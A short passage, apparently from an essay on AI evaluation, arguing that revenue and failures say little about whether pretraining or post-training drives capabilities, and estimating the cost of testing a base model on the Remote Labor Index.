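Company revenue is even less informative about the source of a system's abilities, because customers pay for the finished product and their spending doesn't show which stage of training made it useful. Revenue can also be very large for a young industry and still small compared with the work AI might do. If an AI company earned $60 billion a year, that would equal only 2% of the $3 trillion earned by workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval.

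Failures are still easier to interpret than successes, but a system can fail just because it lacks an application it needs. Post-training also occasionally makes a model worse at something, as when reinforcement learning on maths made Phi worse at programming. A failure is therefore good evidence against prediction alone only when the system had suitable tools and the task resembled what its post-training was meant to improve.

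A direct comparison wouldn't be very expensive. At $50 a project, running a base model on all 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index would cost at most $12,000. In the 2025 evaluations, a judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judgments of each project would take about 137 hours. Adapting the software to a base model would also take work. Lack of outside access to the leading base models is a larger obstacle.
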